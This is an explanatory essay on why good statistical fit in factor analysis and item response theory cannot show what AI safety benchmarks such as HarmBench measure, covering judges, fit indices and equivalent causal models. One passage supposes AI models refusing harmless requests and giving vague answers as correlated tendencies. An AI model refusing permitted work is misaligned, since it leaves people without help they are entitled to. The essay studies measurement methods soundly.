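# Why good statistical fit cannot show what AI safety benchmarks measure

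## Safety benchmarks, constructs and factor models

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model behaves when someone asks it for something harmful or otherwise tries to draw out bad behaviour. Researchers run the same test on many models and publish the scores. Companies cite these scores when they release a model, and auditors rely on them in their recommendations. Scores on different benchmarks often correlate across models, and since about 2023 researchers have studied those correlations with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for intelligence tests. Factor analysis accounts for the correlations among many scores by positing a few unobserved quantities, which the researcher then gives names such as "truthfulness" or "general ability". Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the names are right when a factor model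 closely reproduces the correlations, and the same argument applies to AI models, with some added complications.

### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark starts from a list of prompts, also called items. HarmBench, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail, has 400 prompts on subjects that include cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and misinformation. The AI model under test writes a response to each prompt. A judge, which is a program or another language model with scoring instructions, then marks each response, and the benchmark's score is usually the share of responses that passed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure.

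A model's safety score can depend heavily on which judge grades its responses. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored the responses to each prompt set with every benchmark's judge and rubric. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own judge, which counts almost any answer as a failure, marked 97% of the responses unsafe. The JailbreakBench judge, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. A safety score therefore describes a model together with a set of prompts and a judge, although people commonly quote it as a property of the model alone.

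Suppose a model refuses 92% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, and its developer announces that the model is safe. The percentage describes only how the model responded to those prompts, as scored by that judge, but the developer's claim also covers prompts that nobody has written yet, long conversations, and users with purposes the benchmark's designers never considered. Yu and colleagues object that people routinely confuse resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. They call the benchmark result a proxy of a proxy, because test scenarios stand in for safety and a number computed from model outputs stands in for the scenarios. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 68% used only isolated single-turn exchanges.

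Stewart and colleagues divide the reasoning from a model's benchmark percentage to an announcement about its safety into data (which prompts the model passed), a claim (a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently) and a warrant that connects them. The warrant is that a single property, which they call harmful refusal, drives the models' responses. Psychologists call such a property a construct, meaning something that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Honesty and harmlessness are constructs. A validity claim is the claim that differences in a benchmark's scores reflect differences in a named construct, so that a model scoring 92% has more of it than a model scoring 85%.

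Benchmark designers often leave the construct vague. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that roughly half tested abstract phenomena such as "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only half came with any justification that they measured what they were meant to.

### Two accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to validate a test when there is no adequate measure to check it against. An employer can check a typing test against how well people type, but there is no independent record of how prone to anxiety a person is. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that relate it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A researcher validates a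 test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and psychiatric patients with anxiety score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. These findings increase confidence in the anxiety interpretation because the ambition interpretation would have led researchers to expect different results. They do not prove it, however. For Cronbach and Meehl,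 a construct is "at best adopted", and later evidence can change what researchers take it to be.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Whether a test meets this definition does not depend on what researchers know. An anxiety test could have all the correlations in the example above and still be invalid if its scores respond to something else that correlates with anxiety. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than concentrate on how it relates to other attributes.

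Stewart and colleagues apply this causal definition to HarmBench. Harmful refusal seemed to them a good candidate for a real attribute because developers deliberately train models to decline harmful requests, and this training is an identifiable process that could produce it. But a quarter of the HarmBench items ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. They argue that whether a model does so depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model can pass those items because it does not know the text, which raises its score for a reason unrelated to refusal.

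Correlations have different weight in the two accounts but are not sufficient in either. Cronbach and Meehl list factor analysis among the useful methods of validation, but they warn that high correlations among a test's items support its validity only if the theory of the construct calls for them.

### The factor model

A factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each item or benchmark. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table a response matrix in its textbook on AI measurement. The AI models are the test-takers, as people are in psychology. The items or benchmarks are the indicators, which are the variables researchers can observe.

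Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic model in one line:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of that model's positions on k factors, where k is smaller than p. A factor, or latent variable, is an unobserved quantity included in the statistical model to explain why the scores correlate. L is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns, and each loading is a number for how strongly one benchmark depends on one factor. e is the part of the scores that the factors do not account for, which includes noise and the peculiarities of each benchmark.

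Take three benchmarks and a single factor, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Put all scores and the factor on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

x₁ = 0.8f + e₁

x₂ = 0.7f + e₂

x₃ = 0.6f + e₃

An AI model one standard deviation above the mean on the factor should score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on benchmark 1. We also assume that the errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Benchmarks 1 and 2 then share only the factor f, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Benchmarks 1 and 3 correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and benchmarks 2 and 3 at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 64% for benchmark 1 and 36% for benchmark 3.

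In practice, researchers have the correlations and need to calculate the loadings from them. In this small case, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, the loading of benchmark 1. With more benchmarks and factors, there is usually no exact solution, so software searches for the loadings whose implied correlations are closest to the observed ones. Fit indices summarise how close they are.

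The calculation assumes only that f varies among the models and that the three benchmarks depend on it to different degrees. With the same loadings, the correlations would be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 whether f were a disposition to refuse, the size of the models, or a shared judge's tendency to favor long answers. This is why Stewart and colleagues separate two terms that people often confuse. The construct is the attribute that researchers intend to measure, and the latent dimension is the statistical axis that they estimate from the data.

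In exploratory factor analysis, every score may load on every factor, and the software finds the pattern. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which scores load on which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. Stewart and colleagues applied both to the HarmBench results of 81 AI models. Their exploratory models had between one and ten dimensions and no labels. For one of their confirmatory models, they sorted the items in advance into direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, and gave each group its own factor. The confirmatory approach is riskier because the proposed grouping may describe the data badly, but a person still chooses the labels, only before the analysis instead of after it.

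### Item response theory

The equation x = Lf + e suits scores that vary smoothly, such as percentages. A single HarmBench item gives only a pass or a fail. For data of this kind researchers use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe as latent factor models for categorical responses. The version most common in work on safety benchmarks gives the probability that a model passes an item as

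P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's position on the latent variable is θ. The item's difficulty is b, the position at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination is a, and it does the work of a loading: it sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with θ. Consider a model whose θ is one unit above an item's difficulty. If the item's discrimination is 2, the model passes with probability 0.88. If the discrimination is 0.5, the probability is only 0.62, and a pass or fail on the item tells researchers much less about where the model stands.

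IRT can also have several latent variables, with a separate discrimination for each. The exploratory and confirmatory forms carry over unchanged, and so does the question of what the latent variable is. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits the equation above to a table of safe and unsafe responses and calls θ a model's "latent safety ability". Calling θ "caution" instead would not change the estimates.

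### How factors get their names

Factor analysis software returns a table of loadings, and a person names each factor by judging what the benchmarks that load heavily on it have in common. In the first factor analysis of language-model benchmarks, as Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks. The first author, a cognitive scientist, had annotated each task with the ability it seemed to require, and the names of the three factors, "Language modeling", "Reasoning" and "Comprehension", followed those annotations. The "Reasoning" factor loaded on mathematics problems, but also on BBQ, a test of social bias. "Comprehension" included a mixed group of tasks and correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the models' parameter counts, so someone else with the same table might well have called it "scale".

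This problem is easiest to see when the right answer is known beforehand. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 solid metal boxes but knows no geometry or metallurgy. Swift's staff take 11 measurements of each box, including volume, weight, surface area and cost per pound. Five of the measurements (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) contain all the information, and the other six can be derived from them by addition and multiplication. Swift's principal components analysis yields three factors that account for about 90% of the variance, which he struggles to name and finally calls intensity, shortness and compactness. A four-factor solution comes closer to the truth, with separate factors for thickness, length and width, but Swift has no theory that would give him a reason to prefer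 it.

Researchers can also improve a factor's name as evidence accumulates. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who extracts one large factor from tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, with instructions given in mime, loads strongly on the same factor, which makes the verbal interpretation suspect. The investigator could not have found the mistake from the original table of loadings, because every test in it was compatible with the name.

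Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a factor may be no more than a convenient way of arranging scores. Calling it a real dimension adds what they termed surplus meaning, and whoever adds that meaning bears the burden of proof. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extracts three factors from eight safety benchmarks and describes the factor names as "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs". That caution is easy to lose once a name like "truthfulness" appears in a headline or a table. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, the epidemiologist VanderWeele notes that conclusions from factor analysis often go beyond what the statistics have established, and that researchers often treat a factor as a single real variable with its own causal effects.

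Researchers have a respectable reason to treat factors as real. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that nobody can interpret latent variable models consistently without taking the latent variable to be real. If they are right, a researcher who uses θ to measure safety has assumed that there is something to measure. Needing that assumption does not show that it is true, yet researchers often treat good fit as the missing evidence. They infer from the fit that the factors exist, and then that the factors are the properties they are named after.

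## What a fit statistic computes

In factor analysis, fit means how closely two tables of numbers agree. The observed covariance matrix shows how much each benchmark's scores vary across AI models and how much the scores on each pair of benchmarks vary together. The model-implied covariance matrix contains the values these quantities would have if the fitted factor model were true. Fit statistics summarise the difference between the two matrices, and software can calculate them without information about what the benchmarks contain.

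### Minimising the discrepancy

The software first turns the scores into the observed matrix, S. With eight benchmarks, S has 8 variances and 28 covariances, or 36 distinct numbers, whether the researchers tested 50 AI models or 5,000. The factor model x = Lf + e implies a matrix of the same size:

Σ = LΦL′ + E

L is the table of loadings, and L′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Φ contains the correlations among the factors, and E contains the error variances. With one factor and standardised scores, the formula reduces to the earlier rule that the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

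Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, describes three ways to measure the gap between S and Σ. The easiest to picture is half the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Researchers more commonly use a function that comes from maximum likelihood, a method that looks for the parameter values under which the observed data would be most probable:

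F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

Here p is the number of benchmarks. The vertical bars denote the determinant, a single number computed from a matrix, and tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If Σ equals S, the two logarithms cancel, the trace equals p, and F is zero. Any mismatch makes F positive. The software starts with guesses for the loadings and other parameters, calculates Σ and F, adjusts the parameters to reduce F, and repeats until F stops decreasing. Chi-square, RMSEA, CFI and TLI all derive from the final value of F.

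### Degrees of freedom

The number of degrees of freedom (df) is the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of parameters, t, that the software is free to adjust:

df = p(p + 1)/2 − t

Jöreskog explains that when t is the smaller number, the model imposes conditions on the covariance matrix that must hold if the model is true. The earlier example with three benchmarks had no such conditions, because it had six parameters (three loadings and three error variances) to match six variances and covariances. If the correlations had been 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the loadings would have been about 0.39, 0.52 and 0.77, and the fit would still have been perfect.

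Statisticians call a model with zero degrees of freedom saturated or just-identified. It fits perfectly because it has as many free parameters as there are observed variances and covariances, so its fit is no evidence about the benchmarks. Lei and Wu (2007) add in *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling* that just-identified models with very different content all fit perfectly, so researchers cannot use fit to choose among them.

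Now add a fourth benchmark with a loading of 0.5 to the original three, whose loadings were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. There are ten variances and covariances but only eight parameters, which leaves 2 df. A single factor now requires three products of correlations to be equal:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

With these loadings, the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, and each equals 0.168. If benchmarks 3 and 4 correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, the product r₁₂ × r₃₄ would double to 0.336 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and no four loadings could reproduce the table. The model's 2 degrees of freedom are the two independent equalities among these products, and the model fails if either equality does not hold.

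Adding factors reduces the number of these conditions. For eight benchmarks, an exploratory model has 20 degrees of freedom with one factor, 13 with two, 7 with three, and 2 with four.

### A worked example

Suppose that researchers test 134 AI models on eight benchmarks and fit an exploratory model with three factors, which has 7 df. The chi-square statistic multiplies the remaining discrepancy by the number of AI models, N, minus one:

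χ² = (N − 1)F

Suppose chi-square is 25, so F is 0.188. If the model were exactly true, and the scores were normally distributed and independent across AI models, chi-square would average 7, its degrees of freedom, and would reach 25 in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The researchers should therefore reject the claim that the model fits exactly.

That verdict depends heavily on sample size. With 67 AI models and the same F, chi-square would be 12.4, below the 14.1 needed for rejection at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 AI models, it would be 188. Jöreskog observed that a large enough sample would lead researchers to reject almost any statistical model they use in practice, since few are exactly true. He proposed asking instead whether the model is a reasonable approximation. Fit indices are meant to answer that question, but Kenny (2024) writes in *Measuring Model Fit* that researchers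 mostly compute them when chi-square is significant and they still want to claim a good fit.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) takes the amount by which chi-square exceeds its df and spreads it over the df and the sample:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The best possible RMSEA is zero. In the example, RMSEA is the square root of 18 ÷ (7 × 133), or about 0.14. TIBCO's *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit*, a software manual, explains that dividing by df compensates for model complexity. A model with more parameters generally fits better, so without a correction researchers would always choose the most complex model.

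The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the same excess against a baseline, normally the independence model, in which no benchmark correlates with any other. Writing χ²₀ and df₀ for the baseline,

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The best value of the comparative fit index (CFI) is 1. Suppose the independence model, which assumes no correlations, has a chi-square of 628 on 28 degrees of freedom, an excess of 600. The three-factor model's excess of 18 is 3% of that, so its CFI is 0.97. This means the three factors remove 97% of the independence model's misfit.

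The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) uses the same baseline but compares ratios of chi-square to df:

TLI = (χ²₀/df₀ − χ²/df) / (χ²₀/df₀ − 1)

The baseline ratio is 22.4 and the model's ratio is 3.6, so TLI is 0.88. TLI is lower than CFI because it penalizes the model more for its 29 free parameters. Kenny prefers TLI for this reason, though researchers report CFI more often.

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) needs no chi-square. A residual is the difference between an observed entry of the matrix and the implied one, here on the scale of correlations. SRMR is the square root of the average squared residual:

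SRMR = √[sum of squared residuals / (p(p + 1)/2)]

An SRMR of 0.05 means, roughly, that the implied correlations miss the observed ones by 0.05 on average. We cannot calculate SRMR for the example without the residuals, but because it is an average, it can be small even when the model misses one correlation badly. If a model reproduced 35 of the 36 entries exactly and missed one correlation by 0.20, SRMR would be only 0.03.

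### Why CFI and RMSEA disagree

By the most common conventions, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, the three-factor model passes on CFI and fails badly on RMSEA. Both statistics have the same numerator, an excess of 18, so they conflict only because their denominators differ. With this baseline, CFI stays at or above 0.95 until chi-square reaches 37. With 7 df and 134 AI models, RMSEA exceeds 0.06 once chi-square passes 10.4, so a model with any chi-square between 10.4 and 37 would pass on CFI and fail on RMSEA.

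The baseline makes CFI lenient here. *Understanding the Comparative Fit Index* (van Laar and Braeken, 2021) shows that the independence model's misfit grows with the sample size and the strength of the correlations, and that the larger this misfit is, the more absolute misfit a model can have at the same CFI. If the eight benchmarks had correlated more weakly, so that the baseline's excess was 100 instead of 600, the model's excess of 18 would have given a CFI of 0.82. Hardly anyone expects safety benchmarks to be uncorrelated, so beating that baseline by a wide margin is a modest achievement, especially for a model with 21 more free parameters.

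RMSEA is high here because its denominator contains only 7 df. The same excess in a one-factor model, with its 20 df, would give an RMSEA of 0.08. In *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom*, Shi, DiStefano and colleagues calculated the fit of a one-factor model to data with two factors correlated at 0.6 and every loading at 0.6. As the number of variables grew from 4 to 12, the df rose from 2 to 54 and RMSEA fell from 0.154 to 0.088. CFI fell from 0.876 to 0.842, and SRMR rose from 0.053 to 0.066. The model left out the second factor in every case, but its fit improved a great deal by RMSEA and became slightly worse by CFI and SRMR.

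Sampling error can also inflate RMSEA when df are few. In an example from Kenny, a chi-square of 2.098 on 1 df with 70 cases is not statistically significant but produces an RMSEA of 0.126. In simulated samples of 200 with 2 df and loadings of 0.8, Shi and colleagues found that RMSEA exceeded 0.06 in 17% of samples even though the one-factor model was correct. They advise researchers to rely more on CFI and SRMR when df are few. But the chi-square test, which does not divide by df, is also evidence against the three-factor model in the example. The safest reading is that three factors capture most, but not all, of the correlation among the benchmarks.

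Such conflicts also occur with real data. Lei and Wu fitted a model that predicted children's reading and mathematics ability from two intelligence scales. Its RMSEA was 0.17, but many researchers would accept its SRMR of 0.078. The solution also included a negative error variance, which is impossible. Adding one parameter, a correlation between the unexplained parts of reading and mathematics ability, reduced chi-square from 45.3 to 8.6 and RMSEA to 0.057. Lai and Green conclude that disagreement between RMSEA and CFI need not point to any particular error in the model or flaw in the data. The two indices measure the same discrepancy in different ways, and researchers have not settled what "good" fit means.

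### What never enters the calculation

Everything in the example was computed from the number of AI models, the list of parameters that the software could adjust, and S. The wording of the prompts was not an input. Software that analyses HarmBench results receives columns of passes and failures, which don't show which items ask for copyrighted text.

The names of the factors are not inputs either. If the researchers in the example renamed their largest factor from "honesty" to "verbosity", every loading, chi-square and all the indices would stay the same. The causes of the scores are also not inputs, and as the three-benchmark example showed, different causes can produce the same correlations.

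In a confirmatory analysis, the content of the benchmarks can influence fit indirectly, through the researchers' choice of which loadings to fix at zero. Suppose they sort the eight benchmarks into three groups, let each benchmark load only on its group's factor, and allow the factors to correlate. This model has 17 df instead of 7, and its fit depends on whether the grouping suits the correlations. But the software receives the grouping and not the reasons for it, so identical groups formed for a different reason would give the same result.

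A model can fit well even if its factors explain little of the variance. If every benchmark had a loading of 0.2 on a single factor, the correlations between benchmarks would all be 0.04, and a one-factor model would reproduce them exactly, although the factor would account for only 4% of each benchmark's variance. Kenny notes that a model can also fit well when none of its estimated parameters differs significantly from zero, or when some clearly have the wrong sign.

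### Misfit and fit as evidence

Fit statistics are still useful, because a model with many degrees of freedom makes many predictions that the data can contradict. Suppose a developer claims that a single disposition to refuse harmful requests explains the correlations among 20 safety benchmarks. The model has 40 parameters for 210 variances and covariances, so the data must meet 170 conditions for it to fit exactly. If five benchmarks on social bias correlate strongly with one another and barely at all with the rest, one factor cannot reproduce these correlations, and the developer has good reason to give up the claim.

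Even clear misfit needs interpretation. Robinson (2025) points out that researchers add assumptions to a theory when they connect it to a specific experiment. In factor analysis these include linear relationships and, for the usual chi-square test, normally distributed scores. Benchmark percentages that bunch near 100% are not normally distributed, and Kenny warns that non-normal data can inflate chi-square. Revelle's (2017) lecture slides, *How do you know if a model works?*, list the model, the measurement, the structure and the assumptions as possible explanations for misfit, and add that at least one of them is wrong, "but which one?"

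Good fit gives no comparable reason to change one's beliefs. If a structure is true, its conditions hold, but they can also hold when the structure is false, since other models may imply the same covariances. Lei and Wu compare a well-fitting model to a null hypothesis that researchers have failed to reject, because the model remains plausible, along with perhaps many others that nobody has tested.

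In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) discussed quantitative theories in psychology with free parameters, which include factor models. They argued that before a good fit increases readers' belief in a theory, readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted. Readers must also know how firmly the data exclude those results and whether any of them was plausible. A theory that could have fitted every plausible result gains no support from fitting the one that occurred. Roberts and Pashler could find no example of a theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

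By these requirements, the CFI of 0.97 in the invented example looks weak. The model had 29 adjustable parameters for 36 numbers, so it ruled out relatively little. The data were also imprecise, because with 134 AI models, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.36 to 0.62. The researchers would still have to show that some plausible account of the benchmarks predicts correlations that three factors could not reproduce.

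A good fit is weak evidence for a claimed structure if the model is flexible enough to fit well even when the claim is false. Suppose researchers consider the claim as likely to be true as false, and their model would fit well 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A good fit then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 51%, while a poor fit lowers it to 33%. With a stricter model that would still fit well 95% of the time if the claim were true but only 10% of the time if it were false, a good fit raises the probability to 90% and a poor fit lowers it to 5%.

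However, strictness does not help researchers choose between names for a factor. If "honesty" and "verbosity" would both produce the same pattern of loadings, a good fit is equally probable under either interpretation, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

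## Different models that fit the same data identically

Models with different equations, in which different things cause the scores, can imply exactly the same covariances. Statisticians call these equivalent models. They differ in more than whether a factor is labeled "honesty" or "verbosity", which doesn't change the equations. *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence* (Bentler and Satorra, 2010) treats two models as equivalent if, for every data set, they yield the same implied covariance matrix, and therefore the same residuals, chi-square and fit indices.

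Two statistical models are equivalent only if they fit equally well whatever the data, so a tie on one sample is not enough. Suppose one model fixes the variance of X at 1 and another fixes the variance of Y at 1. Both fit perfectly in a sample where both variances happen to be 1, but their fit would differ in almost any other sample. Adding more AI models to the sample cannot separate equivalent statistical models by their fit.

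### Reversing the arrows

Factor models belong to a larger family, structural equation models, in which factors and observed scores can also affect one another. Researchers usually draw such a model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Take three standardised variables, and suppose that A affects B and B affects C:

B = 0.6A + u

C = 0.5B + v

Here u and v are the unexplained parts, uncorrelated with A and with each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 0.3A + 0.5u + v, so A and C correlate at 0.30, the product of the other two correlations. If we reverse both arrows, so that C affects B and B affects A, the same substitution gives A = 0.3C plus unexplained parts, and the correlation is again 0.30. If B causes both A and C, then A and C share only B, and they correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 once more. All three models imply

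r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC)

Each model has five parameters for six variances and covariances, which leaves one degree of freedom, corresponding to this equality. If the observed correlation between A and C were 0.50, all three models would misfit by the same amount.

AI models' tendencies to refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless requests, and give vague answers could be correlated for different reasons. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might make it refuse harmless ones too, which might then make its answers vague. Vagueness might instead come first, leading the model to refuse harmless requests and then harmful ones. Or a tendency to refuse harmless requests might cause both of the others. A developer who wanted less vague answers would do something different in each case, but the correlations among the three tendencies would be the same.

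Reversing an arrow sometimes changes the fit. If A and C both affect B and have no other connection, they are uncorrelated with each other, so an observed correlation of 0.30 between them counts against the model. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two diagrams with no feedback loops and no unobserved variables are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures (stated in Rahmadi, Groot and colleagues, *Causality on Cross-Sectional Data*, 2015). The skeleton is the diagram without its arrowheads, which shows only which variables are directly connected. A v-structure is a place where two variables without a direct connection both point at a third. The chain from A to C, its reverse and the model with B as common cause are equivalent because they have the same skeleton and no v-structures. The model in which A and C both point at B has the same skeleton but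 also has a v-structure, so it is not equivalent to the other three.

A diagram that directly connects every pair of variables therefore contains no v-structures, so the correlations do not determine the direction of any arrow.

### Rules for producing equivalents

Stelzl (1986) gave four rules for generating equivalent models from models without feedback loops, and Lee and Hershberger (1990) simplified these into one replacing rule. When two variables have the same causes elsewhere in the model, a researcher can reverse the arrow between them, or replace it with a correlation between their unexplained parts, without changing the fit. In the chain from A to B to C, the researcher can reverse the first arrow because neither A nor B has another cause. The researcher can't reverse the second arrow first, because A directly causes B but not C. Once the first arrow points from B to A, B has no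 causes left, so the researcher can also reverse the second arrow. These two steps produce the three equivalent models above.

Hershberger added a rule in 1994 for the arrows between a factor and its indicators. In the one-factor model, where the factor causes all four benchmark scores, a researcher can reverse the arrow to any one benchmark. Whatever that benchmark measures then causes the factor, which still causes the other three scores. The correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2 is still 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because the path between them has the same two coefficients. Suppose, for illustration, that benchmark 1 tests how well AI models follow instructions. In the original model, instruction-following is one effect of a general disposition to behave safely, but in the equivalent model it is the cause of that disposition.

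Raykov and Penev's *On structural equation model equivalence* derives a necessary and sufficient condition for two models to be equivalent, and all of these rules follow from it. The condition also covers models to which the rules don't apply, and it can be used to show that two models are not equivalent.

The rules can also replace a measurement problem with a claim about the world. *Linear Latent Variable Models* (2012), a paper on a statistical software package, gives an example in which a variable X affects a factor, and the factor affects three indicators. Adding a correlation between the errors of indicators 1 and 2 is equivalent to adding a direct effect of X on indicator 3. Either addition leaves a single condition on the data, which is that the covariances of indicators 1 and 2 with X must be in the same ratio as their covariances with indicator 3. Suppose the indicators are safety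 benchmarks and X is the size of the AI models. One researcher could explain a misfit by noting that benchmarks 1 and 2 share a judge, while another could conclude that larger models do especially well or badly on benchmark 3, and both would get the same improvement in fit.

For complicated models, Bentler and Satorra proposed a check that needs no algebra. The researcher fits the first model, saves its implied covariance matrix, and then fits the second model to that matrix as if it were data. If the second model reproduces the matrix exactly and has the same degrees of freedom, the two are equivalent. They tried the check on a three-variable example from Hershberger in which the first and third variables had a covariance of 1.03. Hershberger's model implied a covariance of only 0.339, and the equivalent model reproduced that wrong value exactly. *Testing non-nested structural equation models*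 (2014) points out that the check cannot show whether two models that are not equivalent will fit a particular population equally well.

### Equivalent models in published research

*Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) reviewed 72 articles from four personality and social psychology journals. Only one acknowledged a specific equivalent model, though Breckler thought plausible alternatives were easy to formulate for most of the others. One of the articles modelled how people's feelings and beliefs about something predict their behaviour towards it. At least 26 other models fit its data identically. In one, behaviour influences feelings and beliefs, consistent with an established theory in social psychology that people work out their attitudes by observing what they have done. Another treats all three as correlated components of attitude, with none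 influencing the others.

MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues (1993) surveyed 53 published applications in *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*. They found that equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost universally ignored them. After studying three of the applications in detail, they concluded that the equivalent models often offered meaningful alternative explanations of the data. One of the three was a model from educational psychology, which they showed was equivalent to three others. Management research had not improved much by 2006, when Henley, Shook and Peterson examined 109 studies in *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research* and judged equivalent models a cause for concern in most of them.

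A study of physics students shows how quickly the number of equivalent models grows. Li and Singh (2023), in *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures*, surveyed 1,203 students in an introductory university physics course. They measured recognition (how far students felt that others saw them as physics people), confidence in their physics ability, interest in physics, and identity (whether they saw themselves as physics people). In their preferred model, recognition affects confidence and interest, confidence affects interest, and all three affect identity. The model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.998, an RMSEA of 0.060 and an SRMR of 0.044.

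However, recognition, confidence and interest form three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or a plain correlation. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models, all with those same fit values. Earlier researchers had published models that put confidence or interest first, so the recognition model had real competitors. The choice matters for teaching. If recognition comes first, instructors could raise confidence and interest by giving more encouragement to students who rarely receive it. If interest comes first, recognition is partly a result of being interested, and encouragement might do less. The fit values could not favor any of these models, so Li and Singh preferred the recognition model mainly because of interviews with 70 students, some of whom described losing confidence after an instructor called their questions trivial.

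### A general factor above three factors

The same thing happens when researchers propose a general factor. Suppose that a confirmatory analysis of safety benchmarks yields three factors, F₁, F₂ and F₃, with correlations of 0.6 between F₁ and F₂, 0.5 between F₁ and F₃, and 0.4 between F₂ and F₃. A researcher may suspect that the factors correlate because a "general safety" factor, G, lies above them and affects all three. This is a second-order model:

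F₁ = g₁G + d₁

F₂ = g₂G + d₂

F₃ = g₃G + d₃

Each g is a loading on the general factor, and each d is the part of a factor that G does not explain. If the d's are uncorrelated, then g₁g₂ = 0.6, g₁g₃ = 0.5 and g₂g₃ = 0.4, and the loadings follow in the same way as they did for three benchmarks and one factor:

g₁² = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so g₁ = 0.866

g₂² = (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 0.48, so g₂ = 0.693

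g₃² = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 0.333, so g₃ = 0.577

The three loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly. In the formula Σ = LΦL′ + E, the general factor is only a proposed explanation for Φ, the table of correlations among the factors. Since Φ does not change, neither does Σ. The number of parameters also stays the same, because three loadings replace three correlations. Chi-square, RMSEA, CFI, TLI and SRMR are therefore identical for the two models. If the model with general safety fits well, that provides no evidence for general safety beyond the three correlations themselves.

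The two models do differ for some correlations. If the factors correlated at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the same calculation would give g₁² = 1.4, and the general factor would have to explain 140% of the variance in F₁. If exactly one of the three correlations were negative, g₁² would be negative. Real factors can show either pattern, and neither pattern has a proper second-order solution. So the second-order model can fail where the model with correlated factors succeeds, but when all its values are admissible, the two fit identically. With four lower factors, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. That gives the general factor 2 degrees of freedom of its own, so researchers can test it.

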